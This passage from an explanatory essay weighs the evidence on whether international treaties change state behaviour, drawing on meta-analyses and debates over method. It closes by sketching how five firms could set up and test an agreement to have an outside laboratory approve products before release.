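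Other treaties fit less well. Downs and colleagues concede that the INF Treaty and two later agreements made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so past Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what the country would have done without the treaties. That reply is hard to apply to the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it collapsed. They also treat the Montreal Protocol as shallow, because early studies concluded that producers were ready to make the first cuts anyway. Dugoua's patent evidence counts against that view.

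A treaty can also change behaviour without any threat from other members. Courts may apply it as law, and the reports it requires may give voters new information. The political scientist Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties put issues on the legislative agenda and give campaigners grounds to sue and something to organize around. If the resulting trouble at home outweighs what a government gains by cheating, it will comply even if no foreign government would punish it.

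Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, countries promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Simmons had found that countries that accepted this rule were less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to allow for unrecorded differences between countries that accepted the rule and countries that didn't, and concluded that the commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that her method relied on strong statistical assumptions. When they compared countries that had accepted the rule with similar countries that hadn't, they found an effect close to Simmons's original one.

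Neither method settles the dispute, because matching can't correct for the unrecorded differences that worried von Stein. But Simmons and Hopkins are right that a treaty can both attract countries already inclined to act and change what they do. If the ten signatories in the pollution example would have cut by 20 per cent without the treaty and cut by 25 per cent under it, the simple comparison gives an effect of 25 points, though the treaty caused only five of them.

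### What 82 studies of treaties found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to assess treaties in general. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. They pooled the 82 higher-quality studies, which gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties, and judged only two of the 82 to be at serious risk of bias.

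The review found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but it found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the studies linked the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

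The researchers compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was linked to better results. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues and the record of industry inspections that carried no consequences. But trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, Poirier told Nautilus. He added that treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to do better, perhaps because their members were already like-minded. If so, the small number of countries may not be what made those treaties work.

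Such different treaties may not belong in one calculation. The researchers combined them by converting each result to a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. If one treaty cuts pollution by 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.25 points, and another cuts it by 30 per cent with a standard error of 20 points, their Z-statistics are 4 and 1.5. The first treaty looks more successful because its effect, though much smaller, is estimated more precisely. A high Z-statistic means that an effect probably exists, but not that it is large enough to matter.

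Success is also easier to detect in some fields than in others. Customs officers record trade every day, whereas wars are rare, so a security treaty could work for decades without producing a clear result. A treaty that nearly every country joins leaves few outsiders for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may have had too little rigorous study to show an effect, but they still conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to detect an effect isn't evidence that there was none.

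The researchers had anticipated part of the problem. Their protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, set out separate analyses by policy field, type of enforcement, outcome and study design. Separating the treaties makes each comparison fairer but leaves fewer estimates in it. The result on enforcement is especially uncertain because strongly enforced treaties are rare, and governments may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply.

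Timing raises another doubt. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that treaties' effects were largest when measured from signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date the treaty took legal force. He and his colleagues infer that treaties work by influencing governments during the negotiations. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed when they were already changing their policies, as in the pollution example.

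Even the encouraging result for trade has been disputed. In 2004 the economist Andrew Rose found little evidence that members of the World Trade Organization and its predecessor traded more than other countries, and later studies have come down on both sides. Adding other goals to a trade agreement doesn't reliably achieve them either. Manchin and Santi (2022) studied clauses on labour, the environment and civil rights in the trade agreements of more than 180 countries, and found no consistent improvement in those areas. They considered enforceable and unenforceable clauses separately, so making a clause enforceable on paper was evidently not enough, perhaps because governments seldom enforced it.

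### Choosing a test

Most coordination mechanisms are not treaties, and researchers can test many of them in other ways.

| Test | What it can show | Typical error | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory game | Whether a rule changes people's choices when everything else stays the same | Stakes are small, and a computer enforces the rules | Fehr and Gächter's punishment games |
| Randomised field trial | The average effect on real people and resources | The trial is short, or changes several things at once | The community monitoring trials in six countries |
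| Before-and-after comparison with matched controls | The effect of an actual rule over several years | The groups differ in something that nobody recorded | Birkenbach and colleagues on catch shares |
| Case history | How a mechanism operated and why parties accepted it | Researchers choose famous cases and explain them with hindsight | Rees on the nuclear industry |
| Simulation with AI agents | Loopholes and confusing clauses, at low cost | The agents may not behave like people or companies | *CoopEval* |

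Before-and-after comparisons are most likely to mislead when there is no control group. Almost every country has joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which governments adopted in 2003, so there are hardly any non-members for comparison. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* compared world cigarette consumption with its own earlier trend. Consumption was already falling before 2003, and it fell no faster afterwards. Someone who compared only one date before the treaty with one after it would have attributed the entire fall to the treaty. But the trend method would miss the treaty's effect on any government that acted early because it expected a treaty.

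Two tests with different weaknesses provide stronger evidence than two of the same kind. For instance, Roth's history of British medical clearinghouses and his experiment with Kagel are unlikely to have both favoured the same matching method by mistake.

### Testing a new agreement

Suppose the five firms agree that none will release a new product until an outside laboratory has approved it. They should decide how to judge the agreement before it begins, when nobody yet knows which measure will make it look successful.

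Evaluators first need a record of what each firm would have done without the agreement. Before the terms are settled, each firm could give an auditor a sealed list of its planned products and release dates. If the firms would have delayed their releases by an average of three weeks for their own tests, and the average delay under the agreement is five weeks, the agreement has added two weeks. A firm might pad its list to exaggerate its later restraint, so the auditor should check the dates against staff schedules and orders to suppliers.

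The number of serious faults that customers and independent researchers find after release, relative to the number of users, is a better measure of safety than the share of products that pass the test. The laboratory could raise the pass rate by making the test easier, and firms could raise it by designing products to pass. The laboratory should also keep some of its test secret and change it often. The delay should count as over when anyone outside the firm can use the product, whatever the firm calls the release. Otherwise firms will offer the public "previews" and "experimental versions".

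A pilot that covers only unimportant products would show little, since no firm gains much by releasing those early. The firms should include products they really compete over. They should also put up deposits large enough to deter a breach, which means at least 5 each if inspectors would catch half of all breaches.

Five firms are too few for a convincing randomised trial. If two of them were chosen at random to follow the rule, and the rule had no effect, those two would still have the best safety records one time in ten. The firms could instead randomise products, sending 20 of 40 planned releases to the laboratory and leaving the other 20 with the firms' usual tests. Each firm would have to register what each product contained before the draw. This trial would show whether the laboratory's test makes products safer, but not whether the agreement stops the firms from racing. To find that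 out, they would have to compare release dates with the sealed lists.

While the pilot runs, other people should try to break it. The firms could pay former product managers for every way they find to release early without a penalty, and AI agents could search the draft for loopholes. Someone should also send the laboratory products with deliberate faults, without telling the staff which ones. Even if the laboratory catches all of the first 20, it could still be missing up to about 14 per cent of such faults, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

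The firms also have to write down what would count as failure. They might decide that the agreement has failed if the added delay averages less than two weeks, if serious faults don't fall by at least a third, or if any firm releases a product early and keeps its deposit. An absence of accidents would be a bad criterion for success, because if one release in 50 leads to a serious accident, there is a 45 per cent chance that 40 releases will pass without one even if the agreement has no effect. The firms should also agree on what happens after a failure, or the agreement's supporters will ask for another year.

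Meanwhile, the agreement may be harming people outside it. Trade treaties, the most successful group in Hoffman's review, can do harm that a study of trade flows would miss. Movendi International's *The health impact of trade and investment agreements* summarizes a review that found evidence of significant health risks, though most of the underlying studies were weak. For the five firms, the auditor should watch for harm to outsiders such as customers who have to wait for a useful product and small companies that can't afford the laboratory's fee. The auditor should also track prices, because firms that discuss release dates can easily start discussing prices too. None of the five has much reason to collect these figures, so the task should go to someone they can't dismiss.
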